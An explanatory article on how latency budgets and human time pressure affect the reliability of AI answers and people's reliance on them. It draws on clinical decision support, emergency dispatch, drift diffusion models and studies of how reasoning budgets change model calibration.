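# Trust in AI answers produced under time pressure or latency budgets

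## Machine response time, human time pressure, and what trust means

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems must answer quickly to be useful. A voice assistant that takes half a minute to respond is of little use, and so is a clinical alert that appears after the patient has gone home. Designers therefore set a latency budget, which is the maximum latency, or time between a request and the machine's answer, that they will allow. The people who read the answers are often short of time too. Researchers who study trust under these conditions examine how reliable quick answers are and whether people trust them more than they should. Much of the recent work concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

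Both limits apply in a group of clinics in Nairobi. Michigan Public (2026) reported on Njeri, a clinical officer who sees patients on her own, much as a nurse practitioner does. She heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri said she would have missed it on any other day, and she credits AI Consult, an AI tool that runs inside the electronic medical record of Penda Health, which operates the clinics. Whenever an officer fills in an important field, such as diagnosis or medications, and moves to another, the software sends the notes so far to a language model. The model returns a green, yellow or red signal, and a red one opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before going on.

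*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the trouble Penda's developers had with timing. They first tried calling the model only when a patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the next steps, and taking them back was awkward, so Penda moved the calls earlier. After the launch, staff who sat in on consultations found that responses had become slow because so many requests were running at once. Engineers reworked the code until the average response took under three seconds. Penda chose OpenAI's GPT-4o partly for its low latency, having concluded that timely feedback mattered more than the advantage of slower reasoning models on difficult health questions.

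The officer's own time is a separate matter. In a later trial of the tool, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, found a median consultation of 11 minutes, with or without AI. A faster model gets the alert to the officer sooner, but it adds almost nothing to the minutes in which the officer can weigh it. (Nor does one infant say much about the tool's value: the trial found no significant difference in how often treatment failed within 14 days.)

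### The machine's clock and the person's clock

A machine's response time has parts that designers can change separately. Time to first token is the wait between sending a request and seeing the first piece of the answer. Generation speed is the rate at which the rest follows. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports a chatbot experiment that varied time to first token and held generation speed constant. Participants waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first token, after which the text always arrived at 25 tokens a second. A 250-token answer would thus finish after about 12, 19 or 30 seconds. Response time also depends on where it is measured. The IETF's *LLM Benchmarking Terminology* (2026), a draft vocabulary and not yet a standard, distinguishes measurement on the user's side, which includes network delay, from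 measurement at the server, which excludes it.

Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer. A thinking budget limits the length of this reasoning, usually in tokens. Hidden reasoning adds to the user's wait for the first visible word. At 100 tokens a second, 1,000 tokens of it add ten seconds. A hard deadline is the time after which even a perfect answer is useless. In Nairobi, that is roughly when the officer tells the patient what happens next.

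Time pressure, by contrast, is a limit on the person's own time that is short enough to change how they decide. For example, the American Heart Association wants emergency dispatchers in a high-performing service to recognise a cardiac arrest within 60 seconds of receiving the call, and accepts 90 seconds at most. *Swedish dispatchers' compliance with the American Heart Association performance goals* reports a median recognition time of 113 seconds.

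A fast model does not necessarily help a person under time pressure. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested a model in Copenhagen that analysed emergency calls and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. Dispatchers saw its alerts for a random half of the calls it flagged. They recognised 93.1% of confirmed arrests with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that chance could explain, and took about 1.7 minutes either way. The alerts appeared about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the arrests, so the model's latency did not cause the delay.

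The same time limit can affect people and machines to different degrees. In *The PERFORM Study*, medical residents and language models worked through scenarios in obstetrics and gynaecology. A time limit cut the residents' accuracy from 73.2% to 49.6%. The models' accuracy fell from 76.9% to 67.5%, but that drop could be due to chance.

### How an answer becomes faster

Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *BAR Conjecture*, write response time as a sum that must fit within a latency budget T:

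τC + kρ + (time for other tools) ≤ T

Here C is the number of tokens the model generates, τ is the time per token, k is the number of retrievals (searches of outside documents), and ρ is the time per retrieval. Suppose T is 3 seconds. A hundred tokens at 0.02 seconds each take 2 seconds, two searches at 0.3 seconds each take 0.6, and one database query takes the remaining 0.4. A designer who wants fifty more tokens of reasoning must make some step faster or leave something out.

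Running a model's steps faster generally doesn't change its answer. With faster chips, more machines or better code, the model performs the same computation on the same input, and only small rounding differences can change a word here and there. Penda's rewrite of its code is one example. Another is speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together, keeping only those that pass. If the check is exact, each possible answer is as likely as it would be from the large model alone. MLCommons (2026), the industry consortium that runs the MLPerf speed tests, introduced a standard for the technique along with a low-latency test of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. According to the chip maker NVIDIA, that test requires a minimum token rate five times as fast as the ordinary server test and a time to first token 1.3 times shorter.

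Leaving something out is different, because the system does less work on the question. A designer can switch to a smaller model, as many hospitals in effect do. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a systematic review, found that fairly light statistical methods were common and suggests that most teams were balancing accuracy against the need to keep computation manageable. A designer can also allow less reasoning. GPT-OSS 120B, another model in the MLCommons tests, has a built-in setting for reasoning effort. Zhou and colleagues observe that many voice assistants skip retrieval to save time, at a higher risk of false statements. Finally, the system can cut off the reasoning when time runs out and have the model answer from whatever it has by then.

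Any of these shortcuts can change the answer, but they don't always. A small model will name the capital of France as reliably as a large one, and a document search may not help with an arithmetic question. The speed-accuracy trade-off, familiar from psychology, begins to matter on harder questions.

Speed alone is therefore a poor guide to reliability unless one knows how the designers achieved it. In *Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases*, the fastest system was o1, which reasons before it answers and took 0.71 minutes a case. LLaMA3-70B took 3.20 minutes despite having no separate reasoning stage, so the longer wait did not mean more reasoning. Yet in *Performance evaluation of large language models*, a study of emergency internal medicine, the slowest model, DeepSeek-V3, was more accurate than the fastest, Doubao. These comparisons do not separate the effects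 of hardware, model size and reasoning, so they cannot show how a tighter time limit would affect a single model.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude or belief about how reliable a system is, and researchers usually measure it with questionnaires. Reliance is whether the person follows, changes, checks or rejects an answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and caution that high trust scores do not show whether people follow the right advice. A person may also distrust a system and still have to rely on it, as could happen when there is no time to do anything else.

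In Nairobi the gap ran the other way, with officers praising the tool more than they followed its advice. Every officer with access to AI Consult who answered a survey by Korom and colleagues said that it improved the quality of their care, and 75% called the effect substantial. In the later trial, Agweyu and colleagues examined 1,000 red alerts. An expert panel rated 91.8% of the advice behind them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The survey and the trial are only loosely comparable, because Penda had coached officers and shown them their rankings during the earlier rollout, while the trial added no incentives. The trial figures also don't show why officers departed from the advice. Korom and colleagues point out that an officer who leaves a red alert unresolved may have missed it, skipped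 reading it, or read it and disagreed. Only disagreement is a judgment of the advice. Neither study varied how much time officers had, so it remains unknown how often haste was the reason.

An invented example illustrates the measures of reliance. A person answers 100 questions, each with one right answer, first alone and then after seeing an AI's advice. The advice is right on 80 questions and wrong on 20. The person's final answer matches the advice on 72 of the 80 and on 12 of the 20.

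| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Follow rate | The share of cases in which people adopt the advice, separately for right and wrong advice | 72/80 = 90% on right advice; 12/20 = 60% on wrong advice |
| Discrimination | Follow rate on right advice minus follow rate on wrong advice | 90 − 60 = 30 points |
| Over-reliance | Following wrong advice when one's own judgment or a feasible check would have done better | 9 of the 12: the person first had 7 right, and a quick look-up would have exposed 2 more errors |
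| Automation bias | The tendency to accept a machine's advice uncritically, seen when a correct first judgment changes to match wrong advice | The 7 correct first answers that the person gave up |
| Under-reliance | Rejecting right advice and doing worse as a result | 80 − 72 = 8 questions |
| Weight of advice | For numerical estimates: (final − first) / (advice − first) | First estimate 40, advice 60, final estimate 55: 15/20 = 0.75 |

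Even with a discrimination of 30 points, the person can score lower than someone who accepts every piece of advice without reading it. Suppose the person rejects the other eight pieces of wrong advice and gets six of those questions right. The total is then 78, while someone who accepted everything would have scored 80 with a discrimination of zero. Whether being selective raises the score depends on how often the advice is right and how good one's own answers are, so no single measure in the table is enough.

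Weight of advice is 0 when a person ignores the advice and 1 when they adopt it completely, even if the advice is wrong. It is undefined when the advice equals their first estimate.

Researchers do not agree on what to count as over-reliance, either. Ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed counted every case of following wrong advice, which they call the traditional view. That gives 12 cases in the example. Another ten counted cases where the person abandoned a correct first answer, which gives 7. The definition in the table gives 9 for the same behaviour. These differences make figures from different studies hard to compare. The narrowest count also requires a first answer, which people in a hurry may never form. AI Consult happens to capture one because the officer types a diagnosis before the model comments on it.

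### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 75 are right, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. If 90 were right, it would be perfectly calibrated at that level, but a reader still couldn't tell from the confidence figure which ten were wrong.

People's trust can be calibrated or miscalibrated in the same sense. If a model is right 75% of the time, a person who expects it to be right 90% of the time trusts it 15 points too much, and a person who expects 60% trusts it 15 points too little.

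It can make sense for a dispatcher with well-calibrated trust to act on an alert that is probably wrong, because a missed cardiac arrest can be fatal and a false alarm means an unnecessary ambulance trip. In Copenhagen, only 17.8% of the model's alerts were right, so a dispatcher who gave an alert slightly less than a one-in-five chance of being right had judged it well. Yet on the calls with visible alerts, dispatchers failed to recognise 22 cardiac arrests that they would have caught by heeding every alert. Doing so would also have meant 2,122 false alarms on those calls. Blomberg and colleagues estimate that if dispatchers had heeded every alert from the model, including those the trial suppressed, the number of ambulances sent out would have risen by 2.7%.

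The source of a machine's speed also affects how well users' trust is calibrated. Suppose someone has learned from experience that a model is right 90% of the time, and the provider then cuts the thinking budget at busy hours, so that accuracy falls to 75%. If the answers look the same as before, the user has little reason to expect less and now overestimates the model's accuracy by 15 percentage points. If the provider had instead used faster chips to deliver answers just as quickly, the user's estimate of 90% would still be correct.

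## What decision theory and psychology predict

A person who gets an AI's answer has to decide whether to accept it, and a deadline limits how long they can look for reasons. Psychologists use the drift diffusion model as a standard mathematical account of how people make simple choices over time. Researchers can use it to calculate how much accuracy a person should lose by hurrying, and how much more an AI's advice should sway them when they hurry.

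### Evidence and haste

Suppose a clerk must decide whether an invoice is genuine or forged. Each detail she looks at gives her a little evidence, and some of it is misleading, since a genuine invoice can have a crooked logo. In the drift diffusion model, a running total of the evidence starts at zero and moves up and down, but on average drifts towards the right answer. She decides when the total reaches either an upper boundary, for the right answer, or a lower boundary, for the wrong one.

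Myers, Interian and Moustafa (2022), in *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making*, explain what each quantity stands for. The drift, v, is the average rate at which evidence accumulates, and it is higher for easier questions. The distance to the boundary, a, stands for caution, which people can partly control, so someone told to hurry will settle for less evidence. The starting point reflects any leaning the clerk has before she looks. For noise of unit size, Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give two formulas (tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1):

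accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

average decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

At v = 1 and a = 1, the clerk is right 88% of the time and takes 0.76 units of time on average. Halving a to 0.5 lowers her accuracy to 73% and her average decision time to 0.23. The first 0.23 units of time raise her accuracy from 50% to 73%, and the next 0.53 add only 15 points.

Bogacz and colleagues note earlier proofs that no other procedure reaches a given accuracy in less time on average, so the model is a useful standard for judging decisions made in a hurry. But psychologists built it for rapid choices by practised participants. Reading an AI's answer is slower and messier, so the direction and rough size of these effects matter more than the exact percentages. Time pressure may also speed up the accumulation of evidence as well as lower the boundary. *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to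 uncertainty* (2022) found both effects, and the faster accumulation would recover some of the accuracy lost by settling for less evidence.

### Advice as a head start

Now suppose an AI tool labels each invoice before the clerk looks at it. The simplest way to add this advice to the model is to move her starting point towards the answer the AI recommends. If the shift is s, positive when the advice is right and negative when it is wrong, then

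accuracy = (1 − exp(−2v(a + s))) / (1 − exp(−4av))

The table shows her accuracy for a shift of 0.2 in either direction, again with v = 1.

| | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried (a = 1) | 88% | 93% | 81% |
| Hurried (a = 0.5) | 73% | 87% | 52% |

Wrong advice lowers the unhurried clerk's accuracy by 7 points and the hurried clerk's by 21, while right advice raises it by 4.5 and 14 points. Both effects are about three times as large for the hurried clerk because the advice's head start covers two fifths of her distance to the boundary, up from one fifth, and she collects less evidence that could correct it. Her discrimination between right and wrong advice drops from 74 points to 39. The head start, which is the closest thing in the model to her trust in the tool, is the same in both rows. A questionnaire might therefore find no change in trust even though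 her reliance changed a great deal.

Whether the nudge helps her overall depends on how often the advice is right. According to Bogacz and colleagues, the ideal shift is ln(p/(1 − p)) / 2v, where p is the share of advice that is right. A shift of 0.2 is ideal for advice that is right 60% of the time. With such advice, the gains and losses in the table cancel out, so her accuracy doesn't change, but she decides about 5% sooner if unhurried and 17% sooner if hurried. If the advice is right 80% of the time, the same shift adds about 2 percentage points to the unhurried clerk's accuracy and 7 to the hurried clerk's.

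All this assumes that advice works as a head start, and the best direct evidence is against that. In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues (2021) had 24 people judge whether pairs of simulated aircraft would pass too close to each other. Each person made 2,400 decisions, half of them with an aid that was right 90% of the time. They were right 89% of the time on their own, 94% with right advice and 73% with wrong advice. The researchers fitted a related model in which evidence for each answer builds up separately, and found that advice mainly slowed the buildup for the answer it opposed. The data did not support a version of the model in which advice acted as a head start.

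The difference matters a great deal for predictions about haste. Suppose wrong advice slows the clerk's drift from 1 to 0.735 and leaves her starting point unchanged. Her accuracy falls by the same 7 points when a = 1, but by only 5.5 points when a = 0.5, compared with 21 points for the head start. The threefold loss therefore depends on the head start, and testing it requires experiments that both give people advice and shorten their time.

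Strickland and colleagues did not vary time pressure. Their participants had eight seconds to respond, usually took about two, and lost nine times as much for accepting wrong advice as for rejecting right advice, so they had good reason to keep looking at the aircraft. The mechanism may also change with the quality of the aid. A later experiment, reported in *Automated decision aids* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2022), found that people treated an aid that was right 75% of the time mainly as an advisor. When the aid was right 95% of the time, they counted its advice as evidence for the answer it recommended, and those who did this more also reported more trust.

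Preferences between sources may also work through drift. In *A race to belief* (2025), people chose whether to consult an AI or a human. Their starting point was almost exactly midway between the two, and evidence then drifted towards the AI on factual questions and towards the human on social ones. But choosing whom to ask is different from accepting an answer, and a confident recommendation at the top of a screen might still shift the starting point towards accepting it.

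### When following more advice is rational

Bogacz and colleagues also analyse a hard deadline, at which the person must give whichever answer the evidence favours so far. Suppose the clerk knows that the tool is right 80% of the time and gives its advice the weight this warrants, a head start of 0.69. The table compares deadlines of one unit of time and a quarter of a unit.

| Time allowed | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with advice | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice |
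|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 89% | 95% | 38% |
| 0.25 | 69% | 81% | 97% | 81% |

With the shorter deadline she follows wrong advice more than twice as often, but no other way of combining the advice with what she saw would have made her right more often. The evidence she can gather in a quarter of the time is weak and should seldom outweigh advice from a tool that is right four times in five. An observer who counted only her errors would therefore wrongly suspect over-reliance. Strickland and colleagues make the same point about the term "misuse", noting that someone who always follows an aid more accurate than they are will sometimes follow wrong advice. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), greater reliance under pressure came with gains in accuracy.

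Bogacz and colleagues show that when the ideal head start reaches the boundary, taking the more likely option at once gives the most right answers per unit of time. The clerk should then follow the advice without looking at the invoice. If she has a = 0.5, this happens when the advice is right at least 73% of the time, which is her own accuracy without it. With a = 1, the advice would have to be right at least 88% of the time.

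These calculations assume that she knows how reliable the tool is and that its mistakes are unrelated to hers. If the same clever forgeries fool them both, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right than the model implies. And if the tool is right only 60% of the time but she still treats it as 80% reliable, her accuracy at the short deadline falls to 66%, below the 69% she would have achieved alone. In that case she over-relies on the tool because she overestimates its reliability, and the deadline only increases the resulting loss of accuracy.

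### When it pays to check

The clerk can often do something more definite than look longer, such as searching for the supplier in a register. An ordinary expected-value calculation tells her when that is worthwhile. She should check when

(chance of error) × (chance the check finds it) × (loss) > (checking time) × (value of a second)

Suppose an AI tool tells a clerk that an invoice is genuine, and such answers are wrong 2% of the time. Searching the register takes two minutes and exposes 80% of these errors. Paying a forged invoice costs the firm $500, so the search is worth 0.02 × 0.8 × $500 = $8. On an ordinary afternoon, a second of the clerk's time is worth one cent, so the search costs $1.20 and she should do it. In the last hour before a payment run, when every delay holds up other invoices, a second might be worth ten cents. The search would then cost $12, and she should skip it.

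The deadline raises the break-even error rate for this check from 0.3% to 3%. Other checks can still be worth making. Comparing the account number with the supplier's last invoice might take ten seconds and expose 30% of errors, which is worth $3 and costs $1 even in the last hour.

The chance of error is the hardest of these numbers to know. If the provider cut the model's thinking budget and its error rate rose to 5%, searching the register would be worth $20, and the clerk should do it even in the last hour. If she still believed the error rate was 2%, she would skip the search. She would be applying the rule correctly but still over-relying on the model, because searching was feasible and would have been the better choice.

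People can also check too much. In *When time is money* (Payne, Bettman and Luce, 1996), every delay lowered what participants could expect to win. They earned less when their goal was to choose accurately than when it was to save effort.

### How people change strategy

Few people work out sums like these with a deadline approaching. Most adapt by using rougher methods. *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986; journal article 1988) studied this adaptation by simulation and then by experiment. The simulation compared ten ways of choosing among options and counted the elementary steps each one took, such as reading a value or comparing two values. The most thorough method scores every option on every attribute and weights the attributes by importance. A cruder one, elimination by aspects, starts with the most important attribute, drops every option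 below a cutoff, and moves on to the next attribute until one option is left.

The researchers scored accuracy on a scale where random choice was 0 and the thorough method with unlimited steps was 1. With only 50 steps allowed, the thorough method's score fell to about 0.2 in one of the four settings they tried, while elimination by aspects fell only from 0.69 to 0.56. Under that limit, elimination by aspects was the most accurate method in three of the four settings. The thorough method often ran out of time before examining every option, whereas elimination by aspects had checked each one at least briefly.

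In one experiment, 16 students chose among gambles whose payoffs and probabilities were hidden in on-screen boxes that they opened with a mouse. They had 15 seconds for half the choices and no time limit for the rest. Under the limit they opened 16.7 boxes on average instead of 35.0 and spent 0.49 seconds on each instead of 0.67. They gave slightly more of their time to the most likely outcome, 40% compared with 37%. They also moved towards comparing all the gambles on one attribute at a time, as in elimination by aspects, but this shift was small and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The limit clearly hurt their choices at first, but in the second half of the session they did about as well with it as without it. In *JDM Under Pressure*, Hong and Levent say that people usually speed up first, then leave information out, and change their method when the pressure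 becomes severe.

None of these students had an AI to consult, but accepting a recommendation without looking further resembles another method in the simulation, which picks the option that is best on the most important attribute and ignores everything else. When one attribute mattered much more than the others, that method achieved 90% of the thorough method's score with about 40% of the effort. By analogy, relying on the AI alone should work well if its advice is much more informative than anything else the person could look at in the time. If several clues are about equally informative, relying on the AI alone ignores most of the useful information. The simulation also suggests that a hurried doctor might do better to look briefly at three possible diagnoses than to examine only the AI's top choice in depth.

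### Does haste make thinking intuitive?

Some psychologists believe that time pressure changes the kind of thinking people do. In the dual-process view, a fast, automatic system produces a first answer, and a slower, deliberate one may correct it if there is time. If so, people in a hurry would tend to accept a plausible AI answer because the slower thinking that might have led them to doubt it never started.

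*Thinking Fast Increases Framing Effects in Risky Decision Making* offers evidence for this view. Participants chose among gambles described in terms of either gains or losses. The wording swayed their choices more under time pressure, whether the stakes were real or hypothetical, and the researchers concluded that framing effects come from a fast, intuitive system. Other research had suggested the opposite, that framing effects grow as people deliberate.

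The drift diffusion model can explain the same result with a single process. If the wording gives one option a small head start, a lower boundary will magnify the effect of that head start, as it did with the clerk's advice. A larger bias under time pressure is therefore weak evidence for a separate intuitive system. The two accounts differ more over what extra time would do. On the dual-process view, deliberation can use the time to correct the intuitive response, while on the single-process view, extra time helps only to the extent that there is more evidence to collect. With a drift of zero, accuracy is 50% however high the boundary is. A nurse who has never heard of a particular drug interaction will probably not notice that an AI's answer omits it, even with more time to read the answer.

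Fast judgments are not always poor. Hong and Levent describe the psychologist Gary Klein's interviews with experienced people such as nurses, pilots and firefighters, who seldom compared options side by side. Instead, they recognised a type of situation, thought of one action and imagined carrying it out. In about a minute, a fire lieutenant trying to rescue a woman from a fence below an overpass twice imagined attaching a rescue harness, saw each time that she might fall, and settled on a ladder belt. The belt was too big and she slipped, but colleagues below caught her. An expert could test an AI's suggestion in the same way, by imagining what would happen if they acted on it, but a novice under the same deadline would have much less experience to draw on.

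### What a fast answer suggests

People may also take a quick answer from a machine to be a confident one. The drift diffusion model predicts longer response times as a choice gets closer to 50–50 (*The Drift Diffusion Model*, Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). A colleague who answers at once has often found the question easy, and someone who expects the same of a chatbot will trust it more when it is fast.

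People may also read a quick answer as a careless one. Kruger, Wirtz, Van Boven and Altermatt proposed in 2004 that people judge the quality of a product by how much effort seems to have gone into it, which psychologists call the effort heuristic. They tested the idea with a poem, paintings, and medieval arms and armour. On this view, an instant answer will look as if little effort went into it.

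The same person may hold both beliefs and apply whichever comes to mind. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, prompted some participants to think that good art takes effort and others to think that it takes talent. Only those prompted to think of effort inferred high quality from hard work. Three experiments in *The “Instrumentality” Heuristic* found that people usually like what feels easy, but that people pursuing a goal come to associate effort with whatever will help them reach it. Those experiments concerned people's own feelings of effort, so they apply to a machine's apparent effort only by analogy. They still suggest that someone determined to get a diagnosis right might be more suspicious of an effortless answer than someone who is just curious.

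The formula for decision time shows why a short response time alone is not enough to judge whether an answer is right. A person with a drift (the rate at which evidence accumulates) of 1 and a boundary (the amount of evidence needed to answer) of 0.5 takes 0.23 units of time on average and is right 73% of the time, while a person with a drift of 4.3 and a boundary of 1 takes about as long and is right more than 99.9% of the time. Bogacz and colleagues calculate that a person trying to maximize right answers per minute should answer very easy questions almost at once, because the evidence is clear, and should also guess at once on nearly hopeless ones, because waiting gains so little. They should take longest on questions of intermediate difficulty, which they get wrong about 18% of the time.

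An observer therefore needs other information to interpret a quick answer, most obviously how hard the question seems. If the question seems easy, strong evidence plausibly explains the speed, which should raise trust. Strong evidence is a less likely explanation when the question seems hard, so the answerer appears to have stopped too soon and speed should lower trust. Researchers can test this prediction by varying a machine's response time on easy and hard tasks. Because the prediction depends on how difficult the task seems to the user, someone who mistakes a hard question for an easy one would interpret a hasty answer as a sign of confidence.

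## Accuracy and confidence when a model has less time to think

A quick answer is easier to judge if the model states its confidence. Someone who reads "73, with 95% confidence" does not have to infer from the response time whether the question was easy. But the confidence figure only helps if it stays accurate when a designer shortens the model's reasoning to save time. Researchers test this by giving a model the same questions under different thinking budgets and comparing its confidence with its accuracy at each one.

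### Enforcing a budget and reading confidence

A reasoning model writes a marker between its reasoning and its answer. In 2025 Muennighoff and colleagues proposed budget forcing, a simple way to control the length of the reasoning. Suppose the budget is 2,000 tokens. If the model is still reasoning at the limit, the software inserts the marker to force an answer. If the model writes the marker after only 1,200 tokens, the software replaces it with the word "Wait", and the model continues reasoning, often by rechecking its work.

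Researchers can do this only with models whose output they control token by token. With commercial models, they mostly use the provider's settings, such as a maximum number of thinking tokens or a choice of low, medium or high effort. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, asked for more or less reasoning in the prompt, which sets no firm limit. The method can affect the answer, because a model cut off mid-calculation may have to guess, while a model at a low effort setting can finish its reasoning.

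Researchers can measure a model's confidence in an answer using the probabilities it assigns to each token as it writes. For example, if the answer is 073 and each digit is one token, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.97, the model's confidence in the whole answer is their product, 0.94. Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number between 0 and 100. Many commercial models do not provide token probabilities, so stated confidence is often the only measure available. It is also the measure a user is likely to see.

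Most researchers compare a model's confidence with its accuracy by computing a calibration error. They group the answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

### Answering only above a threshold

In *Is That Your Final Answer?*, Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025) used budget forcing and token probabilities to study selective answering, in which a model answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. They tested two open models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, on 30 hard problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The budgets ran from 500 to 8,000 tokens, and the confidence thresholds were 0, 0.5 and 0.95.

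With a confidence threshold of 0, the models answered every question, and their accuracy rose with the budget. With a threshold of 0.95 and a small budget, they seldom answered but were very accurate when they did. With a larger budget, they answered more questions but got a smaller share of those right. DeepSeek-R1-32B's average confidence in its right answers rose as it reasoned for longer, even as it solved additional problems. Some wrong answers must also have gained confidence, because more answers passed the 0.95 threshold and a smaller share of them were right. Jurayj and colleagues conclude that extra reasoning can help a model distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

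The best threshold depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns nothing and a wrong answer costs r points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering pays on average when

p − r(1 − p) > 0, or p > r / (1 + r)

Jurayj and colleagues considered penalties of 0, 1 and 20 points. For a perfectly calibrated model, the formula gives thresholds of 0%, 50% and 95%.

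In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions. It is about 98% confident in 40 of its answers, of which 39 are right. It is 70% confident in another 30, of which 21 are right, and 30% confident in the other 30, of which 9 are right. The last three columns of the table show its total score.

| Threshold | Right | Wrong | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
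| 0 | 69 | 31 | **69** | 38 | −551 |
| 50% | 60 | 10 | 60 | **50** | −140 |
| 95% | 39 | 1 | 39 | 38 | **19** |

If a designer cut this model's thinking budget and its confidence stayed calibrated, some questions would drop out of the 98% group. With a 95% threshold, the model would then abstain more often but make no more mistakes. This is the main attraction of selective answering for a system with a tight latency budget, but it depends heavily on calibration. If only 36 of the 40 most confident answers were right, a penalty of 20 per wrong answer would bring the score to 36 − 80 = −44, and the model would do better never to answer.

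In the experiment, with a penalty of 1, both models scored far better with a threshold of 0.95 than when they answered everything. Jurayj and colleagues do not claim that 0.95 was the best choice. The experiment used only 30 problems, all in mathematics, so it is unclear whether the result would hold for other kinds of question.

### A conflicting result

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reached almost the opposite conclusion. The researchers took 300 statements from reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which experts label many findings as low, medium, high or very high confidence. They hid the labels and asked models to guess them. They scored the labels from 0 for low to 3 for very high to compare the models' average guess with the experts' average.

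With no reasoning, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash overestimated the experts' confidence in the climate statements by 6%. With a budget of 384 tokens, about four seconds of reasoning at 100 tokens a second, it overestimated by 21.3%. On a second set of labels, which grade the evidence that various substances and exposures cause cancer, the overestimate grew from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens. Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a little reasoning, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum budget of 24,576 tokens.

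Searching the web helped far more than reasoning did, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues infer that the model mostly lacked evidence, but the search may have found the answer itself, because the IPCC's reports are public and print the label right after the statement. Either way, for questions like these, a designer with a few seconds to spare would do better to use them for retrieval than for reasoning.

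### Task, measure or model?

Much of the conflict arises because the experiments measured different things. Lacombe and colleagues compared the model's guess about the experts' confidence with the experts' label, and did not ask how confident the model was in its guess. Suppose Gemini labels a statement "high" when the experts labelled it "medium", but gives its guess only a 40% chance of being right. It has overestimated the experts' confidence without being overconfident in its own answer. The experiment shows that more reasoning biased the model's guesses upwards, which matters to anyone who asks a chatbot how settled a scientific finding is. It doesn't show how more reasoning affected the model's confidence in its own answers, which is what Jurayj and colleagues used.

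*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that token probabilities separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did in models that do not reason before answering, but not consistently in reasoning models. A likely explanation is that once a model's reasoning has settled on an answer, such as 073, the model is almost certain to write it next, whether or not it is correct. In the same experiments, stated confidence predicted whether a model would abstain, even after the researchers controlled for its token probabilities.

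Even with the same measure of calibration, the effect of more reasoning depends on the task. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, asked o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for their confidence at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised average accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, which asks for specific facts, accuracy rose only slightly and the calibration error grew by much more. On questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort, more reasoning made it more confident in its mistakes.

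A model that gives 90% confidence to every answer will look better calibrated as its accuracy rises towards 90%, even if it has learned nothing about its own limits. Extra reasoning can raise accuracy when the model has the information needed to work out the answer. If it never learned a footballer's date of birth, more reasoning adds no evidence but may produce a more convincing case for a guess.

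Yet some reasoning can help with factual questions too. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts and found the reasoning models better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. On two sets of trivia questions, the researchers also stopped the reasoning after each tenth of its length and asked for an answer and a confidence level. As the models reasoned for longer, their accuracy hardly changed but their calibration steadily improved. For one model, the calibration error on the first set was 15.0 points with no reasoning and 4.2 points with all of it. When the researchers removed the passages in which that model considered other answers or backtracked, the error rose to 16.1 points. This suggests that considering alternatives made the model's confidence more accurate.

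The two papers are compatible if the benefit comes early. Yoon and colleagues started from no reasoning at all, while Mei and colleagues started from low effort, by which point a model may already have considered the obvious rival answers. When Yoon and colleagues added "Wait" to prolong the reasoning past its natural end, calibration did not reliably improve. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar levelling off in GPT-5 on 200 multiple-choice questions. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). A right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81, so lower is better. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. The Brier score also improves when accuracy does, so these figures do not isolate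 calibration.

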